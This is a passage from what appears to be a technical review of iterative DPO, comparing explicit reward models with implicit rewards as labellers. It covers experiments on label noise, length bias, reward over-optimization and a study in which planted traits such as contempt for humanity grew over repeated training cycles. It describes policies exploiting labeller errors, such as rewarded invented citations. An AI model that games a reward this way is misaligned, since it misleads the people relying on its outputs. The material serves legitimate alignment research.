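The experiment used one small model, and the final gap of 2.7 points is not large. If each of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts were a simple win or loss, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.6 points. The true standard error is probably lower because both policies answer the same prompts, but it doesn't include variation between training runs. The paper gives a single figure for each condition in this experiment, with no measure of that variation.

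Gemma-2B trained on UltraFeedback was also a favourable case for the explicit reward. In the accuracy tests on unfamiliar datasets, the explicit reward led by 3.6 points with this model, 2.8 with Mistral-7B and 1.3 with Gemma-7B. The same loop might therefore show a smaller difference with either of the larger models.

"Keeping an explicit reward model" combines three properties, and the experiment is meant to vary only the form of the reward. Both labellers stay frozen, and neither has extra preference data. But the implicit labeller is the network that the loop starts from, while the explicit labeller was trained separately. If DPO had taught the policy to overrate some kind of response, the implicit reward would tend to mark those responses as the best and reinforce the mistake. A second network might make different mistakes. Using the implicit reward of an independently trained DPO model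 would have separated the effect of the reward's form from the effect of using a second network.

### Adding an explicit labeller to ordinary DPO

Swamy and colleagues tested whether a loop that labels with an explicit reward model beats ordinary DPO when both learn from the same human pairs. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using about 93,000 posts with human preferences. For each post, the policy wrote 25 summaries and the reward model ranked them. They trained each variant three times and used GPT-4o to compare summaries of 600 test posts.

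Earlier comparisons often set DPO against PPO, so both the training algorithm and the data differed. These runs all used DPO to train the policy, with the same settings. Starting from the fine-tuned model, the loop beat ordinary DPO with the same number of training steps. It also improved a policy already trained with DPO, and did better than a second pass over the human pairs.

Bias in GPT-4o's judgments does not explain the result. Swamy and colleagues also scored the policies on how well they fit the human preference pairs, with a penalty for distance from the reference model, and one round of the loop improved the DPO policy on this measure too. Ordinary DPO had therefore not reached the best policy by a standard close to its own training objective, whereas the equivalence theorems assume exact optimization.

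Swamy and colleagues then tested explanations that other researchers had offered for the gap. One is that DPO on fixed pairs fails to keep the policy near the reference model. But both methods used the same regularization, and the paper cites earlier work in which adding a measured KL penalty to DPO did not close the gap.

Another possible explanation is that explicit reward models make better use of varied data. The human pairs compared summaries from many policies, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which the fine-tuned model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o chose the winner. The loop still improved the DPO policy on this dataset, which it should not have done if variety were the cause. When it started from the fine-tuned model, however, it only roughly matched ordinary DPO.

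Swamy and colleagues find this match unsurprising, since the loop was then replacing GPT-4o's labels with those of a reward model trained to imitate them. The match also suggests that much of the loop's original lead came from training on the policy's own summaries. The loop led when it learned from those summaries and ordinary DPO learned from other models' writing in the human pairs, but it lost that lead on the narrower dataset, where both learned from the policy's own summaries.

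These runs compare explicit labelling with no new labelling, so they change both the source of the responses and the source of the labels. None of them trained a policy on implicit labels. The closest evidence comes from a test that used each of several rewards to select the best of $N$ summaries. Summaries selected with a DPO policy's own implicit reward won more often than unfiltered ones, so the policy's probabilities contained information about quality that its ordinary output did not fully reflect. Selecting with the explicit reward gave better summaries than selecting with the implicit one, whether the fine-tuned model or the DPO policy had written them.

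### Exchanging the labeller in a controlled setting

Zhang and colleagues ran the missing comparison, using the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and single-turn conversations from HH-RLHF. They trained a reward model from Mistral-7B on the human labels, then relabelled the pairs with it so that they would know the "true" preferences exactly. They also used this reward model to evaluate the final policies.

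Their loop had three rounds and eight responses per prompt. Each round used a different third of the prompts, so that the loop used about as many prompts in total as ordinary DPO. They measured how often a policy's response outscored the starting model's response and how often it outscored the dataset's preferred response, then averaged the two win rates.

Ordinary DPO reached 63.3%. The loop with explicit labels reached 41.2% after one round, 61.8% after two and 72.7% after three, so it passed ordinary DPO only in the third round. The same loop with implicit labels finished at 66.8% and was behind the explicit version after every round.

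Moving from ordinary DPO to a loop with implicit labels added 3.5 points, and replacing the implicit labels with explicit ones added another 5.9. So repeated sampling helped even without an explicit reward model, but by this rough division, the choice of labeller accounted for more of the total gain. A variant that trained on the explicit model's probabilities, instead of treating every winner as certain, reached 74.3%.

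The explicit model also did better in an offline test, in which it and an implicit reward each supplied preference probabilities for the original pairs. Policies trained on the explicit model's probabilities had higher win rates and true rewards. The test used no new responses, so the explicit model's advantage does not depend on the iterative loop.

The form of the reward differs in both swaps, and neither labeller has extra data. The labellers may also differ in how separate they are from the policy. Zhang and colleagues describe the implicit labeller in the loop as "induced by the policy", so it is unclear whether it stayed frozen or changed between rounds.

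They also tested the two rewards directly, using each to pick the best and worst of 2 to 16 fresh responses to the same prompt. The explicit reward was more accurate for every number of responses. This test avoids the problem in Chen and colleagues' test, where the implicit reward had helped choose the pairs. In a second test, the explicit reward's estimates of the preference probabilities were closer to the true ones.

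The evidence about probabilities is less reliable. Zhang and colleagues trained with $\beta = 0.05$, but their formula for the implicit model in this comparison omits $\beta$. In the worked example in the first section, omitting $\beta$ would turn a 57% preference into a 95% one. If they used this formula in the calculation, the implicit model would have looked overconfident whatever it had learned. The picking test does not have this problem, because $\beta$ does not change the order of the scores.

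Learning rates could affect both tests. The main text describes the settings as equal, but the appendix lists $10^{-5}$ for the explicit reward model and $10^{-6}$ for DPO. The explicit model's new linear layer may need the higher rate, so the difference is not unfair in itself, but the lower rate may have left the implicit reward less fully trained.

### A judge of the same kind as the labeller

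A more basic concern is that the "true" reward in these experiments is itself an explicit Bradley–Terry model, so the explicit labeller had to imitate a larger model of the same kind. Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF does at least as well as DPO when the reward class contains the true reward, and these experiments come close to guaranteeing that condition.

The judge may also make the same mistakes as the explicit labeller. If both reward models overrate long or confident answers, a policy trained on the explicit labels will learn to write such answers and the judge will reward it for them. The summarization runs and the Gemma-2B run avoid this particular bias because they used GPT-4o and GPT-4 as judges.

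Zhang and colleagues used a different form of true preferences, taken from a language model acting as a judge. They compared three sources of preference probabilities for training a policy on fixed pairs. The last column of the table shows how often the trained policy beat the reference.

| Source of the probabilities | Accuracy | Calibration error | Policy's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit reward model | 82.4% | 0.24 | 77.1% |
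| Gemma-2B, prompted to judge | 52.2% | 0.46 | 70.4% |
| Gemma-2B, trained to judge | 68.3% | 0.32 | 74.8% |

An explicit reward model can thus learn preferences that do not come from another explicit reward model. But the test included no implicit reward and no repeated rounds, so it cannot show whether the 5.9-point advantage in the loop would remain with a different judge.

The table also adds to the doubt that accuracy predicts training results. The prompted judge was barely better than chance, yet the policy trained on its probabilities won 70.4% of comparisons. The policies trained on the best and worst sources were less than seven points apart in win rate, even though the sources themselves were thirty points apart in accuracy.

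### Noisy preference labels

Real preference data contain many questionable labels, and an explicit reward model passes on what it learns from them. Zhang and colleagues randomly flipped a share of the training labels and repeated the comparison between ordinary DPO and the loop with explicit labels. The table gives the average win rate in percent.

| Method | No added noise | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
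| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Loop, round 1 | 41.2 | 40.9 | 19.3 |
| Loop, round 2 | 61.8 | 44.2 | 12.8 |
| Loop, round 3 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

The labels were less accurate than the flip rates alone imply. Before any flipping, about 30% already went against the true reward, because the Bradley–Terry model samples each winner and the response with the lower reward sometimes wins. Randomly flipping 30% of all labels leaves about 58% in agreement with the true reward, and flipping 45% leaves about 52%. The loop kept its lead at 58% agreement but failed at 52%, which is barely better than chance.

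After three rounds at the highest noise level, the policy trained on the reward model's labels won only 17% of comparisons with its starting model, while ordinary DPO won 52%. Random labelling mistakes would have tended to cancel, probably leaving the policy near 50%, so the reward model's mistakes must have been consistent. A reward model trained on nearly random labels still gives every response a definite score, and taking the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses selects for whatever feature that score happens to favour. DPO then trains the policy towards that feature in every round.

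The noise experiment did not include a run with implicit labels, so it does not show which labeller handles noise better. An implicit labeller could fail in the same way, since the loop would also turn its scores into hard labels. DPO memorized coin-flip labels, which also suggests that switching to implicit labels would not clearly prevent this failure. The noise results do support checking a labeller against trusted preferences before starting the loop.

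### Separating the form of the reward from independence

An explicit labeller might help because of its linear layer or because it is a second model with its own training. Singhal and colleagues compared three labellers that distinguish these possibilities:

- an explicit reward model;
- a separate model trained with DPO, which scores responses by its implicit reward;
- the policy itself, which also scores responses by its implicit reward.

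The explicit reward model and the separate DPO model are both independent of the policy and learn only from trusted labels, though their rewards differ in form. The policy's reward has the same form as the separate DPO model's, but the policy also trains on labels it produced itself.

Unlike the other loops, D2PO collects new trusted labels during training. The policy generates only two responses to each prompt, and the labeller marks which is better. At regular intervals, a trusted source labels a few recent pairs, usually the ones where the labeller's confidence was lowest. Both the labeller and the policy train on these labels.

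For the three-way comparison, Singhal and colleagues used tasks where a formula gives the true reward. Depending on the task, the policy had to use as many different nouns as possible, include words from a list of 30, solve arithmetic expressions step by step, or write text that a large language model finds much more likely than a small one does. The policies were small, with 1.3 billion parameters for arithmetic and 125 million for the other tasks. Each task had between 2,600 and 5,600 trusted labels, and the labeller supplied 16,000 to 64,000 more.

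The explicit reward model and the separate DPO model performed similarly overall. Self-labelling failed to converge on the noun and arithmetic tasks and did poorly on the word list, but it was the best method on the likelihood task. Singhal and colleagues suspect that training the policy on its own noisy labels damages its ability to judge. On three of the four tasks, keeping the labeller separate mattered much more than whether it was an explicit reward model or a DPO model.

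The exception may be related to that task's true reward, which is a difference between two models' log-probabilities and so closely resembles an implicit reward. This resemblance would favour implicit labellers, much as an explicit judge favours explicit ones. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the separate DPO model has the same form of reward and still did worse on that task than the policy did when labelling its own responses.

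These findings complicate the Gemma-2B and Pythia results, because both loops compared an explicit model with an implicit reward closely tied to the policy. Some of the difference attributed to the reward's form may therefore come from its independence from the policy. However, tasks such as counting nouns reward particular words, so the implicit reward's sensitivity to wording should do little harm there. A difference due to form might appear in chat even if it doesn't in these tasks.

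Singhal and colleagues did find one sign that a labeller's form matters when it has to learn from new labels. They took explicit and DPO labellers that were equally accurate on the original kind of data and trained them on 50 pairs from early in a D2PO run. The table shows their percentage accuracy on other pairs from the same stage.

| Task | Explicit, before | Explicit, after | DPO, before | DPO, after |
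| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word list | 60 | 62 | 56 | 56.5 |
| Likelihood | 43 | 57 | 44 | 44 |
| Nouns | 48 | 56 | 54 | 54 |

The explicit model adapted on two of the three tasks, while the DPO model hardly changed. Each figure comes from 250 test pairs and is averaged over five small training sets, and the researchers call the result initial evidence. If the result holds more widely, whether the reward model is explicit would matter most to developers who keep collecting human labels during the training loop.

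A reward model that is independent of the policy can still become less accurate without new labels. Singhal and colleagues trained an explicit model on 50,000 pairs and then froze it. Its accuracy on the policy's responses fell as training went on, at times to around 50%. Even so, training with the frozen model gave better results than ordinary DPO on every task. The next table gives the final true reward (higher is better) and includes PPO with the same reward model.

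| Method | Nouns | Word list | Likelihood | Arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | 12 | 6.9 | 0.08 | −17.1 |
| PPO with the frozen explicit model | 24.9 | 6.7 | −0.20 | −13.2 |
| DPO with labels from the frozen explicit model | 33.2 | 7.8 | 0.22 | −3.5 |

A labeller whose accuracy is declining can still be useful if it teaches the policy enough before it becomes unreliable.

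The evidence for chat is more limited. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and a budget of 500 new GPT-4 labels, D2PO reached a higher reward than training the policy on trusted labels alone, but AlpacaEval scores showed no consistent pattern. *D2PO* does not report the three-way comparison of labellers for chat.

A later paper, *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025), reran D2PO with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared its purpose-trained reward model with PairRM, a small public model that ranks responses in pairs. Length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 never differed by more than half a point, and the highest were 22.0% for D2PO and 22.2% for PairRM. Dong and colleagues found a ten-point gap between two explicit labellers, so the effect of changing reward models seems to depend heavily on which ones a developer compares.

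### Using the implicit reward without labelling pairs

*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the newest challenge to explicit reward models. Its method keeps training on the human pairs while the policy also learns from its own implicit reward on fresh responses. It needs no explicit reward model or separate rounds. The paper reports better results than DPO, several reinforcement learning methods and online preference methods across multiple benchmarks.

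Ultra-DPO adds the following term to the direction of the ordinary DPO update:

$$\lambda\,(\beta_1-\beta_2)\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $\lambda$ is a small weight, $\beta_1$ scales the implicit reward and $\beta_2$ scales the penalty for leaving the reference model. The expectation is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so the new term pushes the policy further from the reference model when $\beta_1 > \beta_2$ and pulls it back when $\beta_1 < \beta_2$. The human pairs determine which responses should gain probability, and the self-generated signal adjusts how far the policy moves. This resembles the ideal loop with implicit labels, where extra rounds have the same effect as a weaker penalty.

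Ultra-DPO's success shows that a method without an explicit reward model can be competitive, but it does not isolate the effect of the labeller. Ultra-DPO differs from the reinforcement learning methods in its training algorithm and its continued use of human pairs, as well as in its source of reward. Running Ultra-DPO with an explicit reward model as the labeller, and with the same human pairs, would isolate that effect.

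He and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment on HH-RLHF. As ordinary DPO moved away from the reference model, the accuracy of its implicit reward on held-out pairs kept rising, but its win rate against the reference peaked and then fell. In a run that used an explicit reward model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, the learned reward and the win rate rose together over the range they tested. At small distances from the reference, though, DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO at the same distance. A developer who uses a DPO policy as a labeller therefore cannot rely on its held-out accuracy to tell when the policy has started to get worse.

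## Pipelines that label with the policy's own judgment

In the controlled runs, labels from an implicit reward usually improved a policy less than labels from an explicit reward model. Some complete pipelines have still made large gains with self-labelling. DICE, Chen and colleagues' pipeline based on the implicit reward, raised a Llama-3-8B policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.20% to 27.55% in two rounds, and Zephyr-7B-beta's from 12.69% to 20.71%. These gains depended on corrections to the labels, and most of the gains disappeared in a third round.

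### DICE step by step

Both policies had already been trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. DICE takes about 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs and repeats five steps on their prompts. In round $t$, the latest policy is $\pi_{t-1}$ and the one before it is $\pi_{t-2}$.

1. Sample 16 responses to each prompt from $\pi_{t-1}$.
2. Score each response with the implicit reward minus a length penalty, where $|y|$ is the number of characters:

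$$r_{\mathrm{LR}}(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

3. Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, choosing $\alpha$ so that chosen and rejected responses have nearly the same average length.
4. Mix in a share $\gamma$ of the original UltraFeedback pairs, which Chen and colleagues call experience replay.
5. Run DPO for 300 steps on 9,600 pairs, with $\pi_{t-1}$ as both the starting point and the reference.

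In the first round, $\pi_{t-2}$ is the fine-tuned model that served as the reference in the original DPO run. Searching for $\alpha$ takes little compute because each new value only re-ranks responses that already have scores. Without a length penalty, Zephyr's chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.023 made them 21 characters shorter on average. At that setting, a response needs 23 more points of implicit reward to tie with one that is 1,000 characters shorter.

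The table compares the length-corrected win rates (in percent) of DICE and two alternatives that also reset the reference model each round. One alternative keeps training on the original pairs, and the other prompts the policy to grade its own responses.

| Source of the pairs | Zephyr, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Llama 3, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
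| Original pairs only | 13.40 | 4.58 | – | 22.29 | 22.50 | – |
| Prompted judge | 15.36 | 14.14 | 13.95 | 20.30 | 21.80 | 16.86 |
| DICE | 19.03 | 20.71 | 14.02 | 25.08 | 27.55 | 20.61 |

The third round erased about four-fifths of Zephyr's gain and three-quarters of Llama 3's. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round caused the drop, but they did not test this by running the loop with new prompts.

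They chose $\beta$ and $\gamma$ by their results on AlpacaEval 2, which could have inflated the scores there. With the same settings, scores also rose on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical queries, from 10.17 to 18.45 for Zephyr and from 22.32 to 39.13 for Llama 3.

Part of the gain probably comes from sampling the policy's own responses. DPO can push its loss on a fixed pair towards zero by making the rejected response very unlikely. If the policy often writes a different bad response that isn't in the dataset, nothing lowers that response's probability. Sampling from the policy is likely to find it. This argument supports on-policy data with any reasonable labeller, explicit or implicit.

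DICE also has no run with explicit labels, so its results don't show whether they work better than the policy's own labels. Its 27.55% for Llama 3 falls between the 20.7% and 31.3% that Dong and colleagues got with two explicit labellers, starting from the Llama 3 base model but using different data.

### What keeps DICE stable

Chen and colleagues removed or changed the corrections one at a time. The next table gives Zephyr's length-corrected win rate after one round.

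| Length penalty | No replay | Half the pairs replayed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.32 | 15.92 |
| $\alpha = 0.023$ | 18.88 | 19.03 |
| $\alpha = 0.046$ | 14.40 | 14.91 |

Without either correction, the implicit reward added only 0.6 points to the starting policy's score. The length penalty accounts for most of the first-round gain, but doubling it without replay cut the average response from 2,109 characters to 876 and lowered the win rate. Correcting the labels also worked better than putting a length penalty in the DPO loss, an earlier method that reached at most 16.30 in the same setting.

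Replay mattered more in the second round. Without it, Zephyr never got past the 18.88 it had reached after one round, while replaying half the pairs took it to 20.71. Llama 3 did best when replaying a tenth, reaching 27.55, compared with 26.93 with no replay and 23.59 with half. Chen and colleagues reason that a stronger policy writes better responses and so needs fewer old pairs.

Replay also adds labels from another model. GPT-4 labelled the UltraFeedback pairs, so half of the labels in the best Zephyr run did not come from the policy. The Llama 3 result is better evidence for self-labelling because the policy labelled at least nine-tenths of the pairs in that run.

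### Prompting the policy to judge

Yuan and colleagues prompt the model to grade responses instead of using an implicit reward. Given an instruction and a response, their self-rewarding model writes a short justification and gives a score out of 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. This method needs no reference model or earlier DPO run, but the model must be good at following a grading prompt.

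"Self-Rewarding Language Models" started from Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of instruction following and 1,630 examples of grading. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts. For each prompt, the policy wrote four responses and graded each one three times. The responses with the highest and lowest average grades formed a pair, which was discarded if the averages were tied. The first round of DPO used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

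The raw win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.94% after fine-tuning to 15.38% and then 20.44%. Yuan and colleagues report that the model also became better at grading, although DPO trained it only on responses. The method did not improve the model's mathematics or logical reasoning, so they suggest that it mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

Prompted grading has worked less well with small models. In the DICE comparison, the prompted judge trailed the implicit reward on both policies, and on Zephyr it trailed in the first round even when DICE used no replay. One problem is that whole-number grades often tie. In *IPO*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) instead ask the model whether a response is suitable, and score the response by the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

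On RewardBench, this raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 17.4% with grades to 78.1%, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's from 24.4% to 71.5%. The accuracies with grades are far below 50% mostly because of ties, which the benchmark counts as failures but a training loop would discard, so the gap exaggerates the difference in label quality. Still, the results show that small models can hold more information about quality than appears in their written grades.

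The "Yes" score resembles the third kind of reward model that Razin and colleagues tested, which handled rewording better than the implicit reward. But Razin and colleagues trained their model on preference pairs, while Garg and colleagues rely on the prompt alone. Garg and colleagues use a different prompt for chat, code, mathematics and safety, and mismatched prompts cut Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's average accuracy from 77.7% to 58.4%. They report that policies trained on these labels performed about as well as those trained on labels from leading reward models. Their experiment used a single round of labelling, so it doesn't show whether the scores stay reliable as the policy changes.

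### Repairs based on consistency

Self-labelling can turn a guess into a firm label. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, try to detect guesses by comparing two versions of the model. The current policy and the previous one each rank five responses to every prompt by implicit reward. CREAM then computes $C$, the average share of response pairs that both versions put in the same order, and trains on

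$$C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{chosen},\text{rejected}) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{rejected},\text{chosen})$$

Five responses form ten pairs. If the two versions agree on eight of them on average, $C$ is 0.8, and the loss treats the chosen response as having an 80% chance of being better. The loss on a pair is then lowest when the chosen response's implicit reward is about 1.4 higher than the rejected one's, whereas with a hard label the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. CREAM applies the same $C$ to every pair in a round, so it lowers confidence in all of them, not just the doubtful ones.

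Wang and colleagues tested 7- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models on five sets of science, commonsense and mathematics questions. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Labels | Llama 2, start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama 3, start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Implicit reward, hard labels | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 |
| Implicit reward, CREAM | 49.35 | 48.83 | 50.51 | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 |
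| External reward model and known answers | 49.35 | 58.86 | 59.35 | 80.24 | 83.09 | 82.12 |

CREAM prevented Llama 2's collapse but barely improved the model over its starting point, while the external labels added ten points. Those labels drew on the correct answers, so this is not a fair comparison of implicit and explicit rewards.

The collapse may be partly due to the policy the loop started from. Chen and colleagues start DICE from a DPO-trained policy, whose implicit reward already reflects preferences. Wang and colleagues start from a model with only supervised fine-tuning, so their first implicit reward measures which responses became more likely after training on about 3,400 example answers. Those examples included no comparisons between good and bad responses. Chen and colleagues warn that DICE could collapse if its initial implicit reward is poor.

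Successive models can also agree without being accurate. With Llama 3, agreement rose from 39% to 46% under ordinary self-labelling and from 73% to 92% under CREAM. CREAM's softer labels probably change the policy less, and similar models will agree even when both are wrong. CREAM ranked responses more accurately than ordinary self-labelling, but its accuracy never exceeded 70%. When Wang and colleagues compared the policy's rankings with the external labeller's instead of the previous policy's, Llama 2's average after one round was 50.2% rather than 48.8%, while Llama 3's hardly changed. An independent labeller seems to help most when the policy is weak.

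*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares two judgments from the same model, its written grades and its implicit reward. For Mistral-7B, the two disagreed on about half of the pairs in every round. If two labelling methods make independent errors and agree only half the time, at least one of them must be no more accurate than chance. That is probably the written grades, which were only about 50% accurate on RewardBench.

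Their method, SCIR, uses both judgments at every training step. An extra loss term pulls each judgment towards the other when the other is confident, and DPO trains only on the pairs where the two agree. The labels therefore change during a round, along with the model. The table compares length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Mistral-7B.

| Labeller | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
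| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written grades | 10.65 | 12.58 | 11.37 | 10.74 |
| Implicit reward | 10.66 | 10.43 | 12.52 | 14.15 |
| External explicit reward model | 10.18 | 12.09 | 14.09 | 15.91 |
| SCIR | 10.81 | 14.51 | 18.49 | 24.92 |

The middle two rows also compare implicit and explicit labels, and the explicit model again scores higher, by 1.8 points, though it had extra preference data. SCIR's nine-point lead over the explicit model is the best result here for self-labelling. But SCIR also discards disputed pairs and refreshes its labels at every step, and Zhou and colleagues did not apply these steps to the explicit labels. Dropping the consistency loss or the filter from the third round lowered the result by only 2.2 to 2.5 points, so neither component alone explains SCIR's lead.

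### Scores for steps and tokens

A label on a whole response cannot show where the reasoning went wrong. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses this problem in mathematics, where the original self-rewarding method made no progress. The model proposes several next steps, judges them, continues from the one it chooses, and adds a preference pair at each step.

The implicit reward is a sum of one term per token, and reinforcement learning can use these terms to reward individual tokens. But DPO trains only the total. Two terms of 0.1 give the same total as 1.0 and −0.8, so the training data do not determine how much credit each token should get. This does no harm in an ordinary DPO loop, which ranks responses only by their totals.

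Gao and colleagues fix the problem by training the log-ratio on every partial solution, as described earlier, and then rewarding each token by how much it changes the score. With Qwen3-0.6B, replacing the DPO reward with this one in GRPO training raised average accuracy on reasoning problems from 14.0% to 16.3%. Accuracy reached 16.7% when they also scored likely tokens that the policy had not chosen.

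### When the labeller and the policy share errors

The argument for self-labelling is that the labeller is updated with the policy, while a frozen explicit reward model becomes outdated. Chen and colleagues' agreement test supports this, though their selection of pairs favoured the implicit reward.

An implicit reward can reinforce the policy's own mistakes, which was already a concern in the Gemma-2B run. Updating the labeller every round can make this worse, because the next implicit reward can contain a stronger version of the same mistake. A separate labeller could also be biased, but training the policy would not change that bias.

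Length bias is one example of this process. UltraFeedback's chosen and rejected responses are nearly equal in average length, yet Zephyr's implicit reward strongly favored longer responses. Written grades can also favor length. In Zhou and colleagues' runs with Mistral-7B-Instruct, three rounds of self-grading raised the raw win rate from 16.1% to 28.4% and nearly doubled the average response length. The length-corrected win rate peaked at 26.7% after the first round, then fell to 24.0%, close to its starting value.

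Explicit labellers can also favour length. In the Mistral-7B runs above, average length grew by 346 characters with the external reward model and by 438 with the implicit reward. The difference is modest, so these runs do not show that a separate labeller would avoid the bias. Developers can correct for length because they know to measure it, which is not true of biases they haven't identified.

Consistency checks catch only errors that the two judgments do not share. Suppose each judgment is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the judgments agree on 58% of pairs, and 84% of the agreed labels are correct. If their errors are identical, they agree on every pair and accuracy stays at 70%. Two judgments from one network probably fall in between.

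### A test with planted traits

The objection predicts that a small tendency will grow over repeated rounds. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this by planting traits in language models and training the models repeatedly on their own outputs. In the DPO experiments, they first trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 100 pairs that favoured a trait such as superstitious optimism, mystical language or contempt for humanity. In each later cycle, the latest model wrote the chosen responses and the initial model wrote the rejected ones. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly the trait appeared in answers to 12 ordinary questions.

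When each cycle continued from the previous model, superstitious optimism and mystical language grew strongly and became extreme in some runs. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and the tendency to give harmful advice hardly grew. Most of the models remained coherent, so a developer who checked only for fluent answers could miss the change. Supervised fine-tuning on the models' own outputs rarely had this effect, which suggests that the cause is DPO's repeated push away from older responses.

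No labeller judged the responses in these experiments. The latest model's response always won, so the study tests what repeated DPO does with a consistent preference, not whether self-labelling produces one. One variant comes closer to DICE. It took the rejected responses from the model before the latest one, and the traits still grew. DICE's implicit reward, without the length penalty, would tend to choose the same winners, because its average over each model's responses has a fixed sign:

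$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{t-1}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)}\right] \ge 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{t-2}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)}\right] \le 0$$

The first average is the KL divergence from the newer policy to the older one, and the second is minus the divergence in the other direction. An implicit reward built from the last two policies therefore gives higher scores to whatever the latest round made more common, including a planted trait. This effect should be weaker in DICE itself, because both responses in a new pair come from the same policy and replay adds labels from outside. An explicit reward model would counteract the trait if it scored responses with the trait lower, but it would also amplify the trait if it scored them higher.

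Restarting every cycle from the initial model mostly stopped the trait from growing. The exception was training with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where the trait grew but stopped after the second cycle. Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many DPO cycles build on one another. Their datasets were small, usually 40 to 160 pairs per cycle, so the trait may grow faster or slower in a full pipeline.

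The remedy could also remove improvements that developers want. In the ideal loop, a policy that keeps its original reference stops changing after one round, whether the reward favours good qualities or bad ones. DICE and the self-rewarding model both continue from the previous policy, and both improved further in their second round of DPO. Roe and colleagues measured traits and coherence but not helpfulness, so their results do not show how much of that improvement a restart would lose.

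## How labelling errors build up over repeated rounds

A frozen explicit reward model keeps its original errors in every round, though it doesn't pick up new ones from the policy. Each round of iterative DPO moves the policy further from the responses the reward model was trained on and towards responses it scores too highly. This can lead to over-optimization, where training keeps raising the learned reward after true quality has stopped rising or begun to fall. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), optimizing a fixed reward model almost always raises its score, while true quality improves only for an initial period. Over-optimization is the main argument against labelling with a frozen explicit reward model, but it doesn't favour an implicit reward, because experiments show that implicit rewards have the same problem.

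### Picking the best of several responses

Suppose the true quality of a policy's responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The labeller's score for each response is its quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The loop samples eight responses and keeps the one with the highest score. That response scores 2.01 on average, but its average quality is 1.01, so about half of its apparent advantage is error.

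Unrelated errors make selection less effective, but choosing from more responses still finds better ones. Consistent errors are more dangerous. Suppose one response in 100 contains a trick, such as an invented citation. Its true quality is −2, but the labeller scores it above every response without the trick.

Suppose also that each round teaches the policy to write exactly like its chosen responses. Picking the best of eight in the second round is then equivalent to picking the best of 64 from the starting policy, and doing so in the third round is equivalent to picking the best of 512.

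| Rounds completed | Equivalent selection | Quality with unrelated errors only | Quality with the trick as well | Responses containing the trick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | 0 | −0.02 | 1% |
| 1 | Best of 8 | 1.01 | 0.77 | 8% |
| 2 | Best of 64 | 1.66 | −0.08 | 47% |
| 3 | Best of 512 | 2.15 | −1.98 | 99% |

An accuracy test before the first round would hardly detect this flaw, because only about 2% of random pairs contain the trick. After one round, about 15% do. The flaw becomes easier to find as the policy exploits it, but only if someone other than the labeller judges the new responses. DPO does not copy the chosen responses exactly, so a real loop could deteriorate faster or more slowly than this example.

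*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced the standard way to measure the effect. A large "gold" reward model stands in for people and labels the pairs, a smaller proxy learns from those labels, and the policy is optimized against the proxy. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows a curve of the form

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

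where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the proxy and its training set. The curve rises, peaks and falls. Larger policies performed better overall but over-optimized by about the same amount, so a stronger policy does not make up for a flawed labeller.

### How far a fixed set of comparisons can take a policy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move given the number of comparisons behind its reward. They treat responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, much like the example above. If the policy moves by at most $D$ in KL divergence and learns from at most $M$ comparisons, its average gain in true reward satisfies

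$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

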